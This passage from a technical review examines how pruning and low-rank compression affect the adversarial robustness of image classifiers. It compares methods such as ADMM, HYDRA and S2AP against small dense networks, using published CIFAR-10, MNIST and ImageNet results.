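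The experiments support a benefit up to a point. Guo and colleagues repeatedly pruned and retrained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. Robustness to both kinds of attack rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, and the fall could begin while clean accuracy was still intact. They also tested two MNIST networks that an earlier method had pruned very heavily:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average length of the DeepFool perturbation |
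|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

DeepFool looks for the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes a network's prediction, so a smaller perturbation means a less robust network. Both pruned networks were easier to fool with DeepFool, and LeNet-5 also lost 11 points under FGSM.

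Sparse activations had a similar effect. Using a penalty to increase the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer of LeNet-300-100 from 45% to 76% raised FGSM accuracy from 28.6% to 39.9%. When 95% of these neurons were inactive, FGSM accuracy was only 21.0%, although clean accuracy had barely changed.

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of attacks. For $\ell_\infty$, Guo and colleagues used only FGSM and a randomized version of it, and Pavlitska and colleagues note that the lack of PGD results makes Guo's findings hard to compare with others. The $\ell_2$ results are more convincing because DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both take many steps. Pavlitska and colleagues also describe an unpublished 2018 study by Wang and others, which found pruned networks less robust than dense ones under FGSM. Without adversarial training, neither pruned nor dense networks withstood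 PGD.

Wang and others found that a moderately pruned CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate and more robust than the dense one when both were trained with PGD. One possible reason is that the pruned network amplifies perturbations less. Another is reduced overfitting, which *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports can result from sparsity during adversarial training.

### The argument for a cost

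Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study how a layer's strength is distributed. Two matrices with the same Frobenius norm, 2, show why this matters:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

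The singular values of $A$ are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and those of $B$ are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Low-rank compression, which keeps only the largest singular values, can reduce $B$ to one direction without any loss, but the same reduction would discard three of $A$'s four directions. However, $B$ is more sensitive to an attacker, who can choose a perturbation that raises all four inputs equally. $B$ doubles the length of that perturbation, while $A$ leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged.

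Barsbey and colleagues turn this into a bound for a layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\rho}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $k$ is the number of singular values counted as dominant, and $\rho$ is the share of the total of all singular values that lies outside those $k$. Both are small in a highly compressible layer, which raises the bound. The bound also rises with the spread $\beta$, the relative drop from the largest singular value to the $k$-th, which is large when one dominant direction is much stronger than the others. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ accounts for the overall scale. For $A$, with $k=4$ and $\rho=\beta=0$, the bound is 1, which is exact. For $B$, with $k=1$, it is 4, twice the true value.

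The bound for $\ell_\infty$ attacks applies the same idea to neurons. Its list of values is the row sums of absolute weights, so $k$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ now describe how strongly a few neurons dominate:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\rho}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\rho_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

In each row, $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights and $\rho_r$ is the relative size of the rest. The bound decreases when each neuron has fewer large weights, but increases when there are fewer large neurons.

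To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds together and then multiply by alignment terms, which can be capped at 1. These terms measure how far one layer's strong output directions feed the next layer's strong input directions. If the two are perpendicular, the next layer largely ignores what the first one amplified. For a two-class network with logistic loss, they then obtain

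$$\text{loss under attack} \le \text{clean loss} + \epsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|$$

where $\hat L$ is the bound for all layers before the last and $C$ is the last layer's weights.

This result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result. Pruning lowers the bound when it shrinks a layer's Frobenius norm and raises the bound when it concentrates the remaining weights.

### Experiments with compressible networks

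To separate the effect of concentration from that of scale, Barsbey and colleagues first trained a small MNIST network with a penalty that concentrates the singular values, and reset the Frobenius norm of its hidden layer at every step. Accuracy under attack fell sharply as the penalty grew. The adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction, as expected from the argument.

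The same pattern appeared in several larger networks, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it held under AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The effect could be large even when clean accuracy barely changed. One example was a Swin Transformer, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which was fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that concentrates strength in fewer neurons. Robust accuracy fell from 38.4% with no penalty to 8.3% with the strongest, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. A mild penalty lowered robust accuracy by less than three points, and in some other networks robustness rose slightly before it fell.

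Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with PGD examples at 8/255 making up half of each batch, raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks were still less robust. Barsbey and colleagues then removed filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one of which they had trained to be compressible. The compressible network did not match the unpruned ordinary one in clean or robust accuracy at any level of pruning. But the ordinary network deteriorated much faster as pruning increased, and it eventually did worse than the compressible one. Training for compressibility can therefore help someone who must remove many filters, even though it lowers robustness at full size.

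Another experiment tested whether concentration has a different effect from scale. Increasing the Frobenius norm made a network easier to fool with perturbations computed for each image. Increasing the concentration also made it easier to fool with universal perturbations, single changes that work on many images. This fits the theory, because a dominant direction in a layer is the same for every input.

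Two changes based on the bound improved both accuracies under pruning. One penalizes uneven strength among the strongest 5% of filters in each layer. The other removes filters until each layer has lost the same share of its strength, instead of removing the same number of filters from each layer.

### Why sparsity and low rank differ

The matrices $A$ and $B$ also show that unstructured sparsity differs from low rank. Three-quarters of the entries of $A$ are zero, but its singular values are all equal, whereas $B$ has no zero entries and only one nonzero singular value. Pruning that spreads the surviving weights across neurons can produce a matrix closer to $A$, while low-rank compression moves a layer toward $B$ unless something limits the remaining singular values.

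Barsbey and colleagues tested the difference by adding an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights toward zero. The penalty offset the harm from dominant neurons under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not the harm from dominant singular values under $\ell_2$ attacks, in line with the two bounds.

Low-rank layers need not reduce robustness if their remaining singular values are similar in size. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, trained LeNet-5 on MNIST with 80% of its parameters removed by three low-rank methods. They tracked each layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. It grew moderately in the full network but rose sharply in the low-rank ones. They suggest that the few remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. Their method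 keeps every singular value within a narrow band, such as 0.9 to 1.1, which limits the condition number to 1.22. They report that the resulting networks kept or improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, extend the argument to unstructured pruning. They accept that moderate sparsity lowers the Lipschitz constant, but argue that heavy pruning raises the condition number $\kappa$ until it outweighs this benefit. Their theorem states that

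$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W)$$

and they reason that pruning shrinks $\|W\|$ and so forces $\kappa$ up. This does not follow. The proof treats the network as a single linear map, for which $L$ is never more than $2\|W\|$. The left side is then at most 1, and every condition number is at least 1 anyway.

Their definition also includes singular values of zero, which makes the condition number of $B$ infinite, whereas Savostianova and colleagues' definition makes it 1. A neuron with no remaining weights likewise gives an infinite value, although it amplifies nothing. Feng and colleagues do report better robustness at high sparsity after penalizing both the condition number and the size of the weights, so the method may work for reasons the theorem does not cover.

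### How far the bounds are from robust accuracy

Barsbey and colleagues compared their bound with measured losses on a two-class version of MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of various ranks. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the extra loss under attack, but it was about ten times too high. It can therefore be used to rank networks of this kind by robustness, but not to estimate how robust each one is.

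The problem is worse in deeper networks because the layers' overestimates multiply. If each layer's bound is twice the true norm, as it is for $B$, the product over ten layers is about a thousand times too high, and misalignment between layers can add to the error. Tighter methods exist for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses convex optimization to compute bounds close to the true constant on MNIST networks, and finds that robust training lowers the constant significantly.

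Robust accuracy depends on how many test images have margins large enough to survive an attack, so even an exact Lipschitz constant would not determine it. A global constant describes the most sensitive point in the input space, which may be far from any real image. Operator norms are useful for finding layers that pruning has made unusually sensitive, but choosing between two pruned networks still requires attacking both.

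## Prune a large robust network or train a small one

An engineer could adversarially train a network of the final size from the start, which would take less compute than training a large network and pruning it. For ordinary training, Liu and others (2019) found that this approach was no worse than pruning a large network to the same shape. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested it under adversarial training and concluded that small networks trained from scratch cannot combine robustness with high clean accuracy. Later results, and some of their own, show that this conclusion is too strong.

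### What "from scratch" and "the same size" mean

Researchers use "training from scratch" for three kinds of network:

- A small dense network has fewer filters or units in each layer. It has no mask, and its weights start from new random values.
- A fixed sparse network has the large network's layers and a mask that stays the same throughout training. The remaining weights start from new random values.
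- A rewound sparse network has a mask found by training the large network. Its remaining weights go back to the random values from which the large network started. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that these starting values are what make the sparse network trainable.

Pruning whole filters leaves a small dense network, but pruning single weights leaves a sparse one, which differs from a small dense network in memory, computation and speed even when both have the same number of weights.

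A small dense network can take less memory than a pruned one with the same number of weights, because it doesn't need a mask to record which weights were kept. If pruning leaves 10 of 100 weights, a simple mask with one bit per original weight takes 100 bits. The remaining weights take 320 bits at 32-bit precision but only 80 bits at 8-bit precision, which is less than the mask.

The amount of computation in a pruned network depends on which layers keep their weights. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 applies each weight in its early layers at 1,024 positions per image, but each weight in its last layers at only 16. A sparse network that keeps many early weights therefore performs far more operations than one of the same size that keeps mostly later weights.

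Speed also depends on the chip. If the chip cannot skip zeros, setting weights to zero does not make the network faster, so the fair comparison at equal latency is with the full dense network, which is usually at least as robust.

### Small dense networks against filter pruning

Ye and colleagues built each network in several sizes by multiplying the number of filters or units in every layer by a width factor of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. They trained every size adversarially, and they also pruned the larger networks during adversarial training, using a solver that pushes whole filters toward zero, until each had the shape of a smaller one. Each pruned network was therefore dense and had the same shape as the small network it was compared with, so the two should also match in operations and latency.

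On MNIST, directly trained networks of widths 1 and 2 had 11.35% accuracy with or without an attack, which is the score for labelling every picture a 1. Pruning the width-8 network to width 1 gave 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues had attributed a similar failure of small MNIST networks to a lack of capacity. The pruned network shows that a width-1 network has enough capacity, so the difficulty lies in training it. Ye and colleagues suggest that small networks get stuck at saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at its minimum.

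Changing the initial weights and the optimizer rarely got the width-1 network to train. Of the 21 combinations of seven initialization methods and three optimizers, each run ten times, 19 averaged 11.35% accuracy. Another averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% under attack. The last succeeded in only one of its ten runs, averaging 19.68% clean accuracy and 19.02% under attack.

Ye and colleagues describe even these exceptions as much worse than pruning, but this seems true mainly of the averages. Direct training of this tiny network was unreliable, but if the nine failed runs stayed at 11.35% accuracy, the successful one had about 94.7% clean accuracy and 88.1% under attack. That is close to the network they pruned from width 16, which had 96.19% and 87.79%.

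On CIFAR-10, only the smallest LeNet failed outright. All the ResNets trained, and the width-16 version, a standard ResNet-18, had 82.71% clean accuracy and 49.31% robust accuracy. These are the results for the smaller ones, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it:

| Final width | Trained directly | Pruned from twice the width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.53 / 37.90 | 64.17 / 37.99 |
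| 2 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.21 / 43.14 | 71.80 / 42.86 |
| 4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.12 / 45.49 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 8 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 81.83 / 48.00 |

Pruning clearly helped at width 1, where it added about 7 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 of robust accuracy. At widths 2 and 4, the robust gain was between 0.4 and 2.2 points. The 4.6-point clean gain at width 8 is suspicious because the directly trained network did slightly worse there than at width 4. Ye and colleagues chose each reported checkpoint by its loss on the test images and give only one figure per setting, so differences of less than a point mean little.

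Pruning from a much larger network did not reliably make the result more robust. ResNets pruned to width 1 had between 37.8% and 38.0% robust accuracy whether they started at width 2, 4, 8 or 16. On MNIST, pruning from width 16 to width 1 gave a less robust network than pruning from width 8.

The pruning procedure mattered too. When Ye and colleagues pruned an already trained width-16 ResNet to width 2 in one step and retrained it, the pruned network had 69.47% clean and 42.14% robust accuracy, both slightly below the directly trained network. Without retraining, almost all such networks fell to 10% accuracy, the chance level.

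They also trained small dense MNIST networks from initial weights inherited from larger networks. According to their abstract, this cannot produce both robustness and high clean accuracy, but two of their own results match pruning:

| Widths | Inherited initial weights | Pruning | New initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 98.64 / 94.66 | 98.87 / 94.27 | 98.15 / 91.38 |
| 16 to 8 | 98.96 / 95.49 | 99.01 / 95.44 | 98.85 / 93.51 |

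Inheritance was unreliable for smaller networks. It worked in one of three attempts at width 2 and in none of four at width 1.

### Fixed sparse networks against pruning

Sehwag and colleagues used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to compare HYDRA, which prunes using learned scores, with training from scratch. The dense network had 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% accuracy under PGD attack.

| Sparsity | Trained from scratch | Smallest weights removed, then fine-tuned | HYDRA |
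|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

Sehwag and colleagues introduce the from-scratch figures by asking why one shouldn't train a compact network, but their appendix describes networks trained at different levels of sparsity, so the column seems to show fixed sparse networks. Pavlitska and colleagues cite this paper and Ye and colleagues' paper as evidence that pruned networks are much more robust than compact ones of similar size, but only Ye and colleagues clearly tested small dense networks.

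Networks pruned with HYDRA had robust accuracy 3.9 points higher than networks trained from scratch at 90% sparsity, and 17.1 points higher at 99%. Roughly half of each gain came from pruning a trained network by removing its smallest weights, and the rest came from choosing more carefully which weights to remove. Longer training may also have helped, since HYDRA's networks trained for 220 epochs in total and the paper's standard run is 100.

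Pruning can fail in the same way as training a small network directly. Sehwag and colleagues used the method of Ye and colleagues to prune MobileNet-v2, a compact network, and its accuracy at 99% sparsity was 10%, no better than chance. HYDRA kept 26.4% robust accuracy.

Wider networks lose less robust accuracy when pruned. Sehwag and colleagues report that pruning to 90% sparsity lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the narrower WRN-28-4. The 1.4 appears to be an error. Their results table shows WRN-28-4 falling from 57.2% to 55.2%, a loss of 2.0 points, and 1.4 is HYDRA's lead over removing the smallest weights. The corrected figure makes the advantage of width larger.

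The design of the starting network can matter more than its size. WRN-28-4 had a robust accuracy of 54.2% after 95% of its weights were removed, leaving about 0.3 million. The dense VGG-16, with 15.3 million weights, had the same clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 51.9%.

### Small dense networks at equal parameters and equal operations

*Sparsity Winning Twice* has the most useful comparison, because it includes small dense networks and reports operation counts, in its own units. It used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected each network's checkpoint using held-out training images. Robust Bird is a rewound sparse network. Flying Bird removes and restores weights during training, and Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity.

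| Network | Weights kept | Operations per image | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense | 100% | 260.07 | 81.15% | 51.10% |
| Small dense | 20% | 23.41 | 76.64% | 49.04% |
| Small dense | 10% | 8.19 | 77.13% | 46.81% |
| Random fixed mask | 10% | 25.98 | 75.25% | 47.09% |
| Robust Bird | 10% | 39.01 | 77.96% | 49.09% |
| Flying Bird | 10% | 47.51 | 79.62% | 50.97% |
| Flying Bird+ | 10% at the start | 22.45 | 79.95% | 50.88% |

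Training a small network from scratch worked here. With a tenth of the weights and 3% of the operations, the small dense network reached more than nine-tenths of the full network's robust accuracy. At the last epoch, its robust accuracy was higher than the full network's, at 45.48% against 43.61%, because robust overfitting lowered the full network's accuracy more.

At equal parameters, Flying Bird+ beat the small dense network by 4.1 points, but it used nearly three times as many operations. Flying Bird used almost six times as many. The small dense network with 20% of the weights is a fairer comparison for Flying Bird+ because it needs about the same computation. Flying Bird+ beat that network by 1.8 points of robust accuracy and 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

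Robust Bird only matched the larger of the small dense networks in robust accuracy, while using 1.7 times as many operations. The random mask's robust accuracy was about two points lower than that network's, and it used slightly more computation.

Results also vary between fixed sparse networks. Another random mask with 90% sparsity, which removed different shares of weights from different layers, gave 49.74% instead of 47.09%. Sehwag and colleagues removed the same share from every layer, so their from-scratch figures may understate what a fixed sparse network can do.

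All these figures are for PGD. At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird+ led the full dense network by 0.6 points under PGD but trailed it by 0.35 points under AutoAttack. *Sparsity Winning Twice* reports no AutoAttack results for the small dense networks, so the true gap between them and the sparse networks is uncertain.

### The dense reference level

These experiments began with networks well below the best available. *RobustBench* is a public ranking of robust image classifiers tested with AutoAttack. In a 2024 copy of its table, reproduced in *Initial Query* on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the leading network had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. It was a very large residual network from 2023, trained with 50 million extra synthetic images. Newer networks may have passed it since.

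Under AutoAttack, the dense ResNet-18 in *Sparsity Winning Twice* had 47.41% accuracy and the dense VGG-16 of Sehwag and colleagues had 48.3%, about 24 and 23 points lower. Ye and colleagues' ResNet-18 was about 22 points lower even under PGD, a weaker attack. A method that reduces robustness only slightly on these networks might reduce it more on a stronger one, or less if the stronger one is much wider.

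Training data explains part of the gap. An early-2022 version of the ranking, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, includes three dense networks from one paper, all trained with generated images. WRN-70-16, the largest, had 66.10% robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 had 63.38%, and PreActResNet-18 had 58.50%. The PreActResNet-18 is close in design to the ResNet-18 in *Sparsity Winning Twice* but was 11 points more robust. Better training and more data can therefore improve robustness more than the choice between pruning a large network and training a small one, so a fair comparison gives both networks the same data.

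### Choosing the starting point

If the chip cannot skip zero weights, it makes sense to train a small dense network first. Several random starts can help if training gets stuck, and the best checkpoint to keep is the one most robust on held-out images. The next step is to prune filters from a robust network about twice as wide until it has the same shape. The pruned network is the better choice if its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher by more than the spread between runs. Pruning is most likely to be worth the extra training when the final network is very small. If a large robust network already exists, it can also be used as a teacher for the small dense one.

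If the chip can skip zeros, it makes sense to prune single weights from the widest robust network available or, if there isn't one, to train a sparse network from the start with a method that lets the mask change. In both cases, the right baseline is a small dense network that runs equally fast on the chip, or one that uses the same number of operations if nobody can measure speed yet.

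## Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero, which takes almost no computation. More complex rules use adversarial images to estimate how much each weight contributes to robustness, because a weight's size can be a poor guide to its importance. For example, a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually about 5 adds about 0.5 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.4 on an input usually near 0.5 adds only about 0.2.

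### Lowest magnitude

The magnitude rule sets a threshold $\tau$ for each layer and keeps a weight $\theta_i$ only if $|\theta_i| \ge \tau$. At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten has a magnitude of at least $\tau$. The rule does not use the training images, so it is the same for robust networks as for any others.

In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied it to adversarially trained networks. They removed the weights in 40 small steps, with five epochs of fine-tuning after each. Those 200 epochs take a lot of compute if every image needs a ten-step PGD attack, so they also tried fine-tuning on ordinary images. Their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 are given here as clean accuracy / PGD accuracy, in percent. The dense network had 81.6 / 43.3.

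| Sparsity | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.1 / 40.0 | 84.9 / 31.8 | 80.9 / 41.4 |
| 75% | 63.2 / 28.4 | 85.9 / 32.9 | 80.2 / 40.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 86.1 / 22.9 | 78.4 / 39.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the network pruned to 90% sparsity did no better than chance. Adversarial fine-tuning brought its robust accuracy back to within 3.5 points of the dense network's. Ordinary fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than the dense network's but lost almost half the robustness. The loss was worse on a wide residual network, where robust accuracy was 12.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.7% after adversarial fine-tuning. The robust accuracies are probably all too high because the attack was PGD with only ten steps, but the gaps between the two kinds of fine-tuning are far too large to be explained by a weak attack.

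The magnitude rule may work less well on robust networks because they seem to have fewer weights that are obviously safe to delete. Ye and colleagues plotted the weights of VGG-16 and found fewer near zero after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

### ADMM with a robust loss

Instead of deleting weights from a finished network, an engineer can first train the network to need fewer of them. Ye and colleagues did this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a solver that splits a hard problem into two easier ones. It works with two copies of the weights. One copy, $\theta$, minimizes the adversarial loss and may have any number of nonzero entries. The other, $z$, must be sparse. A third set of numbers, $u$, records how far the copies have disagreed so far. Each round makes three updates:

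$$\theta^{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z^{t} + u^{t}\|_2^2$$

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\theta^{t+1} + u^{t}\big) \qquad\qquad u^{t+1} = u^{t} + \theta^{t+1} - z^{t+1}$$

The first update is adversarial training with a penalty, of strength $\rho$, that pulls the weights toward the sparse copy. In practice it is a PGD attack followed by an ordinary gradient step. The projection $\Pi_S$ keeps the $k$ entries with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. (Ye and colleagues multiply the difference in the last update by $\rho$, which is consistent with their penalty only when $\rho = 1$.)

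Suppose a layer has the weights 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it may keep two of them, and $u$ starts at zero. The projection keeps 0.9 and 0.5, and $u$ becomes 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalty then pulls the third weight toward −0.4. If the network needs that weight to resist attacks, the adversarial loss will oppose this pull, and training might lower the weight only to 0.3. The next projection compares the sums $\theta + u$, which are 0.5 for the second weight and 0.7 for the third, so it keeps the third weight and drops the second. ADMM still selects by magnitude, but a later projection can restore a dropped weight if training keeps it large enough despite the penalty.

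### HYDRA's learned scores

HYDRA, which Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, leaves the weights alone during pruning and trains the mask. It looks for the mask $m$ that gives the lowest adversarial loss on the pretrained weights while keeping at most $k$ of them. To make the mask trainable, it gives every weight a score $s_i$ that can take any value. The full procedure for CIFAR-10 has five steps:

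1. Train the dense network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. Give each weight a starting score in proportion to its pretrained value.
3. For 20 epochs, attack the pruned network with PGD and update the scores to reduce the loss. The weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the weights whose scores have the largest magnitudes, with the same sparsity in every layer.
5. Return to the pretrained values of those weights and fine-tune them adversarially for 100 epochs.

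In the third step, the forward pass uses only the $k$ weights with the highest scores. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator, which treats each mask entry as if it were equal to the size of its score. Leaving momentum aside, a score then changes by

$$|s_i| \leftarrow |s_i| - \eta\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}, \qquad w_i = m_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w_i$ is the weight that the network actually uses, which is zero if the mask has removed it. The product $\theta_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the network switched the weight on. If it is negative, the weight helps and its score goes up. Removed weights have this gradient too, so they can return.

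The starting score is

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}}}\;\frac{\theta_i}{\max_j|\theta_j|}$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron in the layer. Take a single neuron with four inputs, so that the square root is 1.22, and suppose that two of its weights may stay. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update might look like this:

| Pretrained weight | Starting score | Gradient $\partial L/\partial w_i$ | New score | Kept before | Kept after |
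|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.22 | −1 | 1.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | −4 | 0.77 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.29 | No | No |

Before the update, the scores produce the same mask as the magnitude rule. According to the gradients, the weight of 0.6 raises the adversarial loss, while the pruned weight of 0.4 would lower it. The update therefore removes the larger weight and restores the smaller one at its pretrained value. The gradients in this example are unusually large so that a single update is enough.

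In a real layer, the scores are much closer together. A wide layer of VGG-16 has a fan-in of 4,608, so its largest starting score is about 0.036. Modest gradients can reorder scores that small, which may be partly why the square-root factor helps. At 99% sparsity, before fine-tuning, VGG-16 had 35.8% robust accuracy with the factor and 31.6% without it. Replacing the 6 in the factor with other values from 2 to 14 gave between 33.2% and 35.7%.

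The starting scores turned out to matter as much as the robust loss. Sehwag and colleagues replaced them with four standard kinds of random numbers and measured the PGD accuracy of VGG-16 after fine-tuning:

| Selection rule | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, scores proportional to weights | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| HYDRA, random starting scores | 44.8–45.2% | 42.1–42.5% | 36.4–36.8% |
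| Lowest magnitude | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |

When HYDRA's scores started at random, training them on the robust loss produced worse masks than the magnitude rule at 90% and 95% sparsity. It did better only at 99%, by about 2.5 points, and starting the scores from the weights added another 5. HYDRA is therefore best understood as a correction to the magnitude rule. Its masks leave out most of the very small weights, as the magnitude rule does, but keep some fairly small ones in place of larger ones.

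Training the scores for 20 epochs adds about 10% to the training time of the magnitude rule with a single pruning step, and five epochs bring most of the gain. But with fewer than about 5,000 training images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the learned mask was hardly better than the magnitude mask it started from.

### HYDRA against ADMM, and on ImageNet

Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with ADMM using the same dense VGG-16 as Ye and colleagues and the older training recipe of Mądry and colleagues. The dense network had 44.2% robust accuracy. At 90% sparsity, ADMM gave 44.4% and HYDRA 45.1%. At 99%, ADMM gave 34.1% and HYDRA 37.9%. One of the ADMM figures equals the one for the magnitude rule in the table above, but the two are not comparable because the networks in that table trained with about 500,000 extra images and their dense version was nearly 8 points more robust.

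At 99% sparsity, HYDRA also beat ADMM by 2.9 to 6.3 points on five other networks, not counting MobileNet-v2, where ADMM failed to train. ADMM used 100 epochs for the pruning stage, which made its whole procedure about 1.36 times as long as HYDRA's.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the dense ResNet-50 had 32.0% robust accuracy. At 95% sparsity, the magnitude rule gave 19.6% and HYDRA 21.4%. At 99%, they gave 9.8% and 13.0%. HYDRA's relative gain at 99% is large, but the pruned network still lost more than half of the dense network's robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues also tried to improve the magnitude rule by removing the weights in 20 steps. This raised robust accuracy slightly to 19.9% at 95% sparsity but lowered it to 8.4% at 99%.

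Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain HYDRA's results. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the dense VGG-16's accuracy from 51.9% to 48.3%, and the 95% sparse version's from 48.7% to 44.8%. The drops are 3.6 and 3.9 points, so pruning barely widened the gap between the two attacks.

### Second-order saliency and vulnerable features

A different way to rank weights is to estimate directly how much the loss would rise if each were gone. Removing a weight changes it by $-\theta_i$, and a second-order approximation of the loss gives

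$$\Delta L_i \approx -\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \frac{1}{2}\,H_{ii}\,\theta_i^2$$

Here $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weight moves. At the end of training the slope is close to zero, so only the second term remains. A weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 2 has a saliency of 0.25. Unlike the magnitude rule, this rule would remove the larger weight first. The estimate considers one weight at a time, so it can be inaccurate when pruning removes nearly all of them together.

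*Masking Adversarial Damage* (MAD; Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) estimates each weight's saliency for the adversarial loss, removes the least salient weights in a single step and fine-tunes the rest adversarially.

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, focus on features, the values that a network computes in its hidden layers, instead of weights. They call a feature vulnerable if it changes a lot when an attacker perturbs the image. If a feature is 2 on a clean picture and 0.5 on the attacked one, its distortion is 1.5. The method learns a mask that suppresses vulnerable features, and it penalizes the vulnerability of those that remain. The mask also has to keep the classification loss low, because a vulnerable feature may still be needed to tell two classes apart. The survey by Piras and colleagues does not include this method in its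 benchmark, so it is hard to compare with the others.

### Criteria from 2025 and 2026

A learned mask depends on which scores fall just above the cutoff. In the four-weight example, the two scores on either side of it differ by only 0.03, so a small further change would reverse the exchange. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, search for scores that still give a low adversarial loss after such a change:

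$$\min_{s}\;\max_{z}\; \hat L\big(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_l\| \le \gamma\,\|s_l\| \text{ in every layer } l$$

The function $M$ builds the mask from the $k$ highest scores, and $\hat L$ is the loss on adversarial images. The structure is the same as in adversarial training, except that the inner maximum is over perturbations of the scores. After five ordinary epochs of score training, each update moves the scores one step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original scores. The limit $\gamma$ is below 1% in all the experiments. S2AP can be added to HYDRA, HARP or any other method with learned scores, and it adds one gradient computation per update to the ten for the PGD attack.

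Adding S2AP to HYDRA produced modest gains for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 46.76% to 47.27% at 90% sparsity and from 36.10% to 37.24% at 99%, with a spread of more than a point between runs. The full method also perturbs the remaining weights during fine-tuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the mask.

Piras and colleagues also measured robust accuracy before fine-tuning, when the networks differ only in their masks. On CIFAR-10, S2AP gave the better mask in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the median gain was about 0.7 points, roughly the spread between runs. The gains were larger on VGG-16. At 99% sparsity, S2AP raised accuracy before fine-tuning from 20.54% to 29.67% with HYDRA and from 24.22% to 36.41% with HARP. These gains shrank to 0.85 and 0.66 points after fine-tuning, which repaired most of the damage done by the worse masks.

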